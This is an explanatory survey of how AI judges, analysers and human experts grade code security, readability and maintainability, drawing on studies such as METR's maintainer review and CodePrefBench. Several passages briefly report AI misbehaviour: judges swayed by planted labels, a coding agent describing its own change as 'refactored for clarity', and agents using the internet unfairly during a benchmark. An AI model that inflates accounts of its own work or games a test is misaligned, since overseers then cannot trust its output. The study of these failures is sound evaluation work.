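Letting an agent choose what to read has had mixed results too. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which agents could look up related functions as needed. They were better than simpler set-ups at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, but the simpler set-ups often had higher F1 scores. One possible reason is that the simpler set-ups flagged more code, since a judge that flags everything gets a good F1 score on a balanced set without distinguishing any vulnerable function from its repaired version.

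The eight agents that Yang and colleagues tested differed most on the harder flaws. The top four found about half of these, and the other four found at most a fifth. Neither missing context nor what they were asked to do can explain the differences between the agents, because all of them could read the full project and were reviewing for security.

The misses suggest that the agent had more trouble reasoning about code than searching it. In 68% of them, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. One of the flaws was in Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in isolation. After a change, part of Wasmtime expected a new kind of table number, but code outside the change still passed the old kind, so a program could reach the wrong table. A developer would not know what to fix from a general warning about bounds there.

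*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) gives another example. A reviewer rejected a dangerous change because of how it displayed secret information, but the real flaw was that the code never checked whether the user owned the data. A benchmark that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would count this as a success, but a developer who followed the reviewer's advice would leave the vulnerability in place. The 1-or-0 judge in *GoodVibe* gives no reasons, so nobody can tell whether it was right for the wrong reason.

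How readily an agent reports problems also affects how many flaws it misses. Yang and colleagues also tested two sets of tools designed for security reviews. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points compared with the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because of cases where the agent reported nothing. Anthropic's tools raised recall by 7.7 points but cost more and produced more reports to read.

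These tests all asked about security, so it is harder to say how much a judge misses when the question doesn't mention it. Leaving security out could have a large effect, since some coding agents in the LSCBench tests wrote much safer code when the task asked for it. A judge asked only which program is "better" might likewise overlook flaws that it could recognise, so it is safer to ask explicitly for a verdict on security.

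### What agreement with an analyser shows

A judge can get a near-perfect score on a security benchmark and still be no better than a static analyser if the analyser supplied the labels. For the security questions in CodePrefBench, for example, a judge chooses between a program that an analyser flagged and a version that it did not flag.

Suppose 100 programs are vulnerable and the analyser detects 25 of them, roughly the recall that CodeQL had on Copilot's answers to SecurityEval. A benchmark built from its reports will contain only those 25. A judge that recognises only those 25 will score 100%, though its recall on the full set is 25%. A judge that recognises all 100 would get the same score.

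The benchmark can even penalise a better judge. If the analyser wrongly classified the `replace` in Version D as a valid check, the benchmark would label D secure, and a judge that detected the `....//` trick would be marked wrong.

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* studies 2,315 pieces of code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers ran several analysers, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 44 to 46 of them. Combined detection and repair rates had risen from about 50% a year earlier to between 75% and 80%, which suggests that newer models are more capable. But since all 56 flaws came from the analysers' warnings, the study can't show whether the models would find flaws that the analysers missed. The models also reported several kinds of vulnerability in a harmless line that wrote a message to an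 error log.

Flaws that people found without static analysis make a better test. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a 2024 study in which seven models consistently did better than leading static analysers at detecting security problems in code reviews. Their own collection is also suitable because it includes reports from outside researchers and security firms, although some of the internal reports came from static analysis. To measure what a judge adds, one could run an analyser on a collection like this, set aside every flaw it reports, and count how many of the remaining flaws the judge can find and explain.

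## Using an AI judge to rate readability and maintainability

A working attack shows that code is insecure, but readability and maintainability have no equivalent test, so researchers usually test an AI judge of these qualities by comparing its verdicts with people's. A judge could match people's opinions well and still be a poor guide to how easily another developer could change the code.

### Comparing the judge with experts

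Suppose a team wants a judge that picks the more readable of two programs. One of its test pairs is Versions B and C of the file-reading function. Both are safe, but C is much harder to read.

The team should have several experts label the same pairs independently. With only one expert, the team can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or a matter of taste. How often the experts agree with each other also shows how much agreement to expect from the judge, since it can't agree with all of them when they disagree.

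The team should also show the judge every pair twice, once with B first and once with C first, to check for position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. If the judge picks the first program both times, it has no stable preference between the two, and neither verdict should count. Without this check, a judge that always chose the first program would score 100% if the better program always came first.

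### Correcting agreement for chance

When most of the code is good, two graders who usually say "good" will often agree by luck. Suppose an expert and a judge each label 100 snippets:

| | Judge says good | Judge says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says good | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Expert says bad | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The AI judge agrees with the expert on 88 snippets, fewer than the 92 they would agree on if the judge rated every snippet "good" without reading any.

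Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if both graders kept their overall rates of "good" and "bad" but assigned the labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the expert rates the code "good" 92% of the time and the judge 90%. By chance, both would choose "good" in 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of cases and "bad" in 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%, so chance agreement is 83.6%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that always rates code "good".

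*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, those up to 0.60 moderate and those up to 0.80 substantial. These labels are conventions, and looking at the individual errors is often more useful. In this example, the judge found only three of the eight snippets the expert considered bad, and the expert disagreed with seven of its ten "bad" verdicts.

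Kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes sense for "good" and "bad" but not for ratings from 1 to 5. For ratings, or for more than two graders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which can count close ratings as partial agreement. Like kappa, it has a maximum of 1, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

### How much experts agree about style

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four ways: how many comments they have, how far they divide the work into separate functions (modularity), how much time and memory they need (complexity), or how readable they are according to a formula. The formula combines surface features such as line length with some of the structural metrics described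 earlier.

The team recruited 73 people with a software engineering background and a computer science degree. Three of them rated each pair of programs from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. One pair was two versions of a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, the first with few comments and the second with many. One expert gave the pair a 5 and the other two gave it a 1.

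Such disagreements were common. This table shows how far apart two experts' ratings of the same pair were on average:

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who ignored the code and rolled a die to choose one of the six ratings would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts' average gap on commenting was only slightly smaller. This comparison is rough because the gap expected by chance depends on how often the experts used each rating. The smaller gap for readability could mean that they agreed more, or only that they used the middle of the scale more often.

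Mokhova and colleagues chose not to calculate an agreement statistic such as kappa or alpha because, they argued, a subjective preference has no correct answer to agree on. That is reasonable for a study of preferences, but it means we don't know how much the experts agreed beyond chance. Some of the disagreement may also come from haste, since rating about 90 pairs of programs took an hour in a pilot, or about 40 seconds per pair.

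If experts disagree this much about comments, a team can't treat one expert's preference as the correct label for training or testing a judge. These results don't mean that readability is purely a matter of taste, though. Both programs in each pair were usable, and it is harder to agree on which of two reasonable styles is better than to agree on a choice between clear code and Version C.

### A judge can be close to the average and still be useless

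Five models then rated the same pairs on the same scale. Mokhova and colleagues measured how far each model's rating was from the average of the three experts' ratings:

| Model | Distance from experts' average, all pairs | Readability pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.89 | 2.12 |

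Three of these models came closer to the experts' average rating than the experts came to each other's ratings, which differed by 1.74 on average. This comparison favors the models, because an average is easier to match than an individual rating. For example, if three experts give ratings of 1, 1 and 4, their ratings differ by 2 points on average, but a judge that answers 2 matches their average exactly.

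Comparing each expert with the average of the other two is fairer. The published gap of 1.74 implies that this distance is between 1.31 and 1.74. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3 70B were about as close to the experts as another expert would have been, Qwen3-Coder-30B was slightly closer, and the other two models were further away.

Qwen3-Coder-30B is still not a good judge of readability. Its ratings on the readability pairs were the closest of the five to the experts', but the rank correlation between them was only 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both ranked the pairs in the same order. It probably scored well because its ratings fell near the experts' usual answer, much like the judge that says "good" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were further from the experts' ratings but had a correlation of 0.32 with them.

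The other four models mostly chose the ends of the scale, while GPT-5 mini used each rating about as often as the experts did. On readability, the two distributions were nearly identical. But GPT-5 mini often gave those ratings to different pairs, so comparing only the distributions would overstate how well it agreed with the experts.

When an AI judge disagrees with an expert, the fault may lie with the judge, the expert or the question, and reading a sample of their explanations can show which. In one pair, GPT-5 mini strongly preferred bubble sort, which is simple but slow on long lists, to merge sort, which is normally much faster. Mokhova and colleagues cite this as an example of brittle reasoning. The model's explanation was that this merge sort kept removing the first item of a list, which forces Python to move all the others. If that description of the code is correct, the objection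 is partly right, because moving the items removes merge sort's theoretical advantage, though bubble sort would probably still be slower in practice. The expert who defended merge sort mentioned only its textbook speed.

### Choosing one style in words and another in code

In a separate experiment, Mokhova and colleagues tested whether 13 models' stated preferences matched their choices. They first asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". In a new conversation, they asked it to choose between the two programs that fitted those descriptions. They also repeated the test with the order reversed. These are some of the results:

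| Model | Same choice in words and in code | Same choice after reversing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

Tossing a coin would give about 50% in both columns. The second column shows that Qwen3-8B chose by position in every case, so it usually gave the same answer to both questions whatever they contained. This explains its high consistency in the first column. GPT-5 mini did best after the order was reversed, but its choice still changed on more than a third of the pairs. Asking both questions in one conversation, or adding two worked examples, did not reliably help.

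The figures in the first column are low, since a model that chose at random would match its own stated preference half the time. GPT-5 mini chose the opposite in three quarters of cases. This may be because the second question only asked which program the model would "prefer", without naming the quality that differed. A model might say it favours low complexity and then choose the slower of two programs because it is shorter. GPT-5 mini gave reasons like this for some of its ratings.

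The models may therefore still be able to recognise which program has more comments. The experts had to pass a short test of this before taking part, but the models did not take it. The result is mainly a warning against asking a judge which program is "better" and assuming that it will weigh readability the way it says it would. The judgments that changed when the order was reversed are harder to justify, since the programs and the question stayed the same.

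### When a label decides the verdict

Irrelevant cues other than position can also affect a judge. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested eleven of them by adding a short note about each answer to the judge's prompt, without changing the answers. One note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the unrefined draft.

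The test used 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model, when it had to choose between two programs:

| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
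| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

In every row, the judge did barely better than chance on average. The notes only changed which answer it tended to choose. If the researchers had tested only one order of the answers, the "confident tone" note would have seemed to make the judge excellent.

Qwen3-4B was more accurate, averaging about 71% on the same task, and the notes affected it less. Their effect was largest on hard pairs. When the second answer was the correct bug fix, calling the first one "refined" lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points on easy pairs and by 18 on hard ones.

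Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but to save money they reported its results only with the correct answer first. The "refined" note raised its accuracy on generated programs from 80.0% to 89.2%, but the note may only have made it choose the first answer more often. In judging which of two tests was right, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, so the effect of a label is evidently hard to predict.

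Each of these pairs had an objectively correct answer. Judging readability is more like judging a hard pair, because the code provides weaker evidence, so labels may well have at least as much influence there. Labels also occur naturally. A coding agent may describe its own change as "refactored for clarity", and a judge that reads this may be grading the claim instead of the code. Removing such descriptions is safer, but comments inside the code have to stay because they affect its readability.

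For the same reason, some tests of a correctness judge don't work for a readability judge. Crupi and colleagues rewrote correct programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python programs that it had previously accepted. These rejections were clearly mistakes because the programs were still correct, but a readability judge should lower its rating if someone replaces a meaningful name with `var`.

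### Checking explicit requirements

AI judges have done better when the question has a definite answer. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build complete programs, mostly in C++, from written specifications. Tests determined 80% of the score and a code review the other 20%. In the review, scripts checked the simplest rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. An AI judge checked rules that required some interpretation, such as one against a bookstore program keeping its main data permanently in memory.

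Several people reviewed the same submissions using the judge's criteria. In 85.2% of cases, the judge agreed with the majority of them on whether a submission broke a requirement, and kappa was 0.71. The judge in the invented example had higher raw agreement, at 88%, but a kappa of only 0.27 because nearly all of the snippets were good. The figures in *ProjDevBench* imply that chance agreement was only about 49%, so violations must have been common and a judge could not have scored well by giving the same answer every time.

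This is the strongest result for an AI judge in these studies, though Lu and colleagues do not report which model they used, how many submissions they checked or how many people reviewed them. The result also concerns requirements the customer had written down. Some of these affect maintainability, but a program can meet all of them and still be confusing.

### Do written rules make a better judge?

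One explanation for these results is that models apply stated rules well but often don't match people's unstated preferences. If so, a team could improve its judge by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that defines each rating. The evidence only partly supports this idea.

The same judge in *ProjDevBench* also rated readability, and Lu and colleagues report a strong correlation with people's ratings. This may not count against the explanation, even though readability is largely a matter of taste. The people and the judge worked from shared criteria, and averaging several people's ratings removes much of their disagreement. Whole projects probably also differ more in quality than two working solutions to a small problem. Correlation also ignores consistent errors, so a judge that rated every project two points too high could still correlate perfectly with people's ratings.

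A clear rule is also not enough if the judge has trouble checking it. Whether code does what its description requires is a definite question, but Crupi and colleagues found that models often got it wrong. They had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, then ran tests to see which ones worked. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. Its agreement with the test results (kappa) was 0.21 for Java and about 0.10 for Python. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current judges can do.

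Crupi and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a rubric, although it concerned short English summaries of code. Nine people rated the summaries for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, following a written rubric that explained each rating. GPT-4-turbo rated the same summaries with and without the rubric. The rubric lowered its agreement with the people on all three qualities in both programming languages. For the conciseness of Python summaries, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.36 to 0.03. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rubric raised agreement in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three.

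People may benefit more from such instructions. In an older collection of summaries rated by 226 developers, agreement on accuracy (alpha) was about 0.2, while the nine people with detailed instructions reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The older summaries came from much weaker tools and the raters were different, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. If rubrics do help people agree, they give a judge more consistent ratings to match. Part of the judge's success in *ProjDevBench* may therefore come from the reviewers sharing a standard rather than from the judge's skill at following rules.

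A better test would give the same code to the same judge and experts, with and without a rubric, and compare all the kappas. If only the experts' agreement with each other improved, the rubric would have clarified the question without improving the judge. The test should include current models, since the newest models Mokhova and colleagues used date from 2025, and those from OpenAI and Google were smaller versions.

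Even a rubric that works doesn't cover problems its writer didn't think of. A rubric for the file-reading function might check for two blocks of code that do the same job, names that don't describe what they hold, and double negatives in conditions. Version C fails all three checks and Version B passes them. But the confusing one-line version of the parcel-cost function would also pass.

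## Asking human experts, and what they miss

A maintainer who saw the one-line parcel-cost function could reject it immediately, even if no rubric covered that kind of trick. The main reason to pay for expert review is that experts can object to things nobody listed in advance. But experts also overlook flaws, disagree with each other and sometimes reject code that their own project has already accepted, so their verdicts need checking too.

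### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR, an AI research organisation, published a direct comparison between tests and maintainers. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 software projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues.

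The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

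Some conditions favoured the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which projects often require.

METR then scored each model on the share of issues where its patch passed the tests and the share where a maintainer would also merge it. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected in both scores, which seems reasonable because the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues that the 31 failed patches covered. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, the second score was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the first.

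### Adjusting for inconsistent verdicts

To measure this inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which the maintainers accepted merged human patches, so that models would not lose points for strictness that also led maintainers to reject some human work. A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of issues would have an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all of the human patches passed the tests.

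Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says in summary that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged. These averages put the share at about 61% before the adjustment and 42% after.

The adjustment is correct only if maintainers wrongly reject good patches from humans and models equally often, and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad patches, dividing by 0.68 makes the models look better than they are, and the true gap is wider. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects, and been more willing to accept them, which would make the true gap narrower.

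The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is substantial across that whole range, but its size is less certain than METR's published margin of error suggests, because that margin doesn't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers also estimated how close patches were to being acceptable, which gives another check on the result. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. If every patch at this level counts as a success, the gap is 23.8 points without any adjustment. Much of the maintainers' inconsistency therefore seems to be about finishing touches.

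The study can't show how often two maintainers would agree, because METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and had only one for each of the other projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but the pytest figure could reflect either the project's strict standards or the strictness of its one maintainer in the study.

Adding reviewers would reduce the noise, though slowly. Suppose each maintainer has a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, independently of the others. A majority vote of three maintainers would accept it 76% of the time, and a majority vote of five would accept it 81% of the time. If the maintainers share an objection to a patch, adding more of them won't help.

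### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions). The balance between these reasons varied by model:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The oldest model, with the fewest patches to review |
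| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that did not fix the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more rejected only for poor quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much worse code quality than the Claude models |

On the tests, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4.5 did barely better than Opus 4. The maintainers saw nearly the reverse. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost equally on the tests, but the maintainers thought GPT-5's code was much worse.

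The 24-point gap reflects more than maintainability problems. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, which better tests could have caught. A measure of maintainability should count only the rejections for code quality. The study provides little evidence about security, which was not among the listed reasons for rejection.

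Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch in response to review comments, as human developers usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also had to work without their projects' usual automated checks, and the issues were old.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing, because five models are too few to tell. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when only models that were the best at their release are included. The blog Entropic Thoughts argues from the same data that acceptance rates had not risen for more than a year.

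### A smaller study with larger patches

The maintainer study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and considered none of the 15 ready to merge.

All four patches that passed lacked adequate new tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read or easy to break. One of the four did not work correctly.

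These patches were still useful. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to complete an issue. A yes-or-no verdict counts a patch that needs 15 minutes of work the same as a worthless one.

The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and their time estimates were rough. The patches were also much larger than those in the later study (the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17), so reviewers had far more to object to. The difference between the two acceptance rates, 0% and about 23%, is therefore not evidence of progress.

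### Writing down what maintainers want

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up with newer models, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers wrote down in advance what a patch must do for them to accept it, instead of reviewing each patch. Tests and scripts check some of these criteria, and an AI judge checks others, such as readability. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

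One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that the program should use for every warning. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer wanted the first version below, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like the second:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
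std::cerr << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place (`std::cerr` is the standard channel for errors), so no test of their current behaviour can tell them apart. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send half of the message to the wrong place. This is a maintainability flaw, like the duplicated branches in Version C, and a maintainer gave it as a reason for rejecting the code.

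Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to LLM Reference's *frontiercode main*, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100 in an updated version of the benchmark by October 2026. The two versions may not be strictly comparable. For example, the updated version gives zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

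These scores are weighted averages, and a patch can lose points for minor faults that would not stop a merge, so they don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The benchmark's developers work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Their claim that the benchmark makes far fewer grading mistakes than SWE-Bench Pro comes from their own analysis.

Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total, but the criteria can then be used to grade any number of models without further expert time.

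### Developers choosing between two programs

Most teams cannot hire maintainers for 40 hours per task, so they may ask ordinary developers to compare programs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CodePrefBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier for its security labels, to test how well this works. The study recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair of programs by majority vote.

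Tests determined which program was correct, a count of processor instructions determined which was more efficient, and a static analyser determined which was more secure. This table compares the developers with some of the models:

| Quality | Pairs | Three developers | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 68.9% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
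| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 71.3% |

The developers left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks unsolved, depending on the quality being tested. They did best on correctness, which they could check by running the code, and beat every model on it. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do as well as the developers. Even on correctness, the developers made careless mistakes. In one task that asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, all three overlooked the word "lower-case".

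Each of the three developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 minutes. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage. Experienced developers cost much more, and at $60 an hour the same work would cost about $23. The most accurate models cost about a hundredth of the $6.10 estimate.

The benchmark has no separate category for readability or maintainability. The closest is a fourth set of pairs, for which the developers chose the program they would rather use. The team started with 309 tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the three developers' choices did not conflict. The rest presumably ended in ties or disagreements, which fits the wide disagreement about style described in the previous section. On the remaining pairs, which should have been easier, the best model matched the developers' choice 71.7% of the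 time.

### What the security scores measure

The details of these results support a much weaker conclusion than "people can barely judge security, and models are nearly perfect at it."

The developers could call two programs equally secure, and they did so for 153 of the 207 pairs, earning half a point for each tie. On the other 54 pairs, their choice matched the label about 47 times (87%). They therefore scored low mainly because they saw no difference between the programs, and they rarely preferred the one labelled vulnerable. The models were instructed to pick a winner, but Gemini 1.5 Pro often returned a tie anyway, which explains its lower score.

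Some of the ties may have been right. To make each pair, the team had GPT-4o repair a program that the analyser had flagged, then checked that the warning had gone. If the repair only hid the flaw from the analyser, or if the flaw was harmless in that program, "equally secure" was the better answer. The models' near-perfect scores on this benchmark, as on any labelled by an analyser, don't show that they can find flaws the analyser would miss.

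However, the developers did make real mistakes. In one pair, both programs look up a running process by its number. They differ roughly like this:

```python
os.popen(f"ps -p {pid}")
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid])
```

The first line passes its text to the operating system's command interpreter. If an attacker supplies `1; rm notes.txt` as the process number, the interpreter looks up process 1 and then deletes the file. The second line passes the same text to the `ps` program as a plain value, so nothing is deleted. All three developers chose the first version as more secure, so taking the majority's choice did not help.

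None of the developers took part as a security specialist, so their score doesn't show how well a security engineer would do. Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may require specialised expertise.

The developers' confidence would not have revealed the problem. They could rate it as low, high or very high, and nobody chose "low" for any quality, so a team that sent only low-confidence verdicts to a specialist would have sent none. The developers were "very" confident in 19.2% of their security verdicts but only 11.3% of their efficiency verdicts, although they did much better on efficiency. Some of that confidence may have been justified, if they were sure that two programs were equally secure and the label was wrong.

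### Reviewers find more when asked about security

The CodePrefBench developers knew that the question was about security, but a reviewer of an ordinary patch usually gets no such hint. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such a hint matters with 150 reviewers, most of them experienced developers. They all reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which handled user registration and contained two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's password to a log file when a database operation failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

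The reviewers received different instructions at random:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but it also reports that 28 of the 41 reviewers found the flaw, which is 68%.)

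With one added instruction, reviewers' average detection rate was 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate without it. Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists made no significant further difference, even the short one, which covered both flaws.

The reviewers' explanations suggest that both attention and knowledge affect which security problems they notice. Several who had no security instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as structure and readability. The only one in that group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Most of those who were asked to look for security problems but missed MD5 said they lacked the necessary knowledge.

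While preparing the experiment, the researchers also gave the code to two security engineers, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to establish a rate, and these two knew the review was about security. Still, they did much better than the other reviewers did with the same checklist.

Given these findings, acceptance in METR's study is weak evidence that a patch is secure. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch, but nobody asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Maintainers had also failed to catch the vulnerable changes to Firefox, OpenSSL and other projects that AI agents later detected.

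### Confidence in insecure code

The person who wrote a program with an AI assistant may be a particularly poor judge of its security. In an early experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). They let 33 of the participants use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 worked without it.

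In one task, similar to the file-reading function, participants had to write code that opened a file from a given path but refused anything outside the folder `/safedir`. Of the people with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it. The assistant's code often checked whether the path began with `/safedir` without first working out where the path led, which is the mistake in MITRE's example of path traversal. One participant asked the assistant to block files outside the folder, received this check and accepted it.

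On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, those whose file-opening code was insecure trusted the assistant far more (an average rating of 4.0) than those whose code was secure (1.5).

The effect on security is less certain. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks that Perry and colleagues analysed, but the difference across all five was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056) after they adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The control group was also very small, and Codex is now obsolete. The more lasting lesson for grading is that someone other than the author should judge the code, since an author who trusted the assistant too much when writing it is likely to do so again when judging it.

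The experiment is also good evidence that security experts can agree on whether code is secure. Two of the researchers first listed the mistakes participants had made on each task and defined what counted as secure. For the file task, a solution had to block both the two-dots trick and symbolic links. Two raters then graded every answer. Their agreement (kappa) on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the five tasks, which is substantial or better.

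Clear definitions probably explain much of this agreement, but both raters could still overlook the same attack and agree on a wrong verdict.

### Reviewing with an AI critic

People and models make different mistakes, so they may do better together. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code. They compared its comments with those of contractors paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the model's comments in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than the contractors.

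The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was filtering out false alarms. This result alone provides little evidence about maintainability, because the experiment was about bugs and the contractors did not maintain the code.

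Today's models are much stronger, and the balance between person and model may have shifted. For security, it still makes sense for a critic to suggest possible flaws and a specialist to check each one, ideally with a working attack. This division of labour is riskier for readability, because the critic's comment may change the reviewer's opinion.

### Choosing the right expert

Together with the earlier evidence on style, these studies suggest a different expert for each quality:

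| Quality | Whom to ask | What makes the verdict unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A security specialist who did not write the code, with an explicit request to look for vulnerabilities | Attacks that the specialist does not think of |
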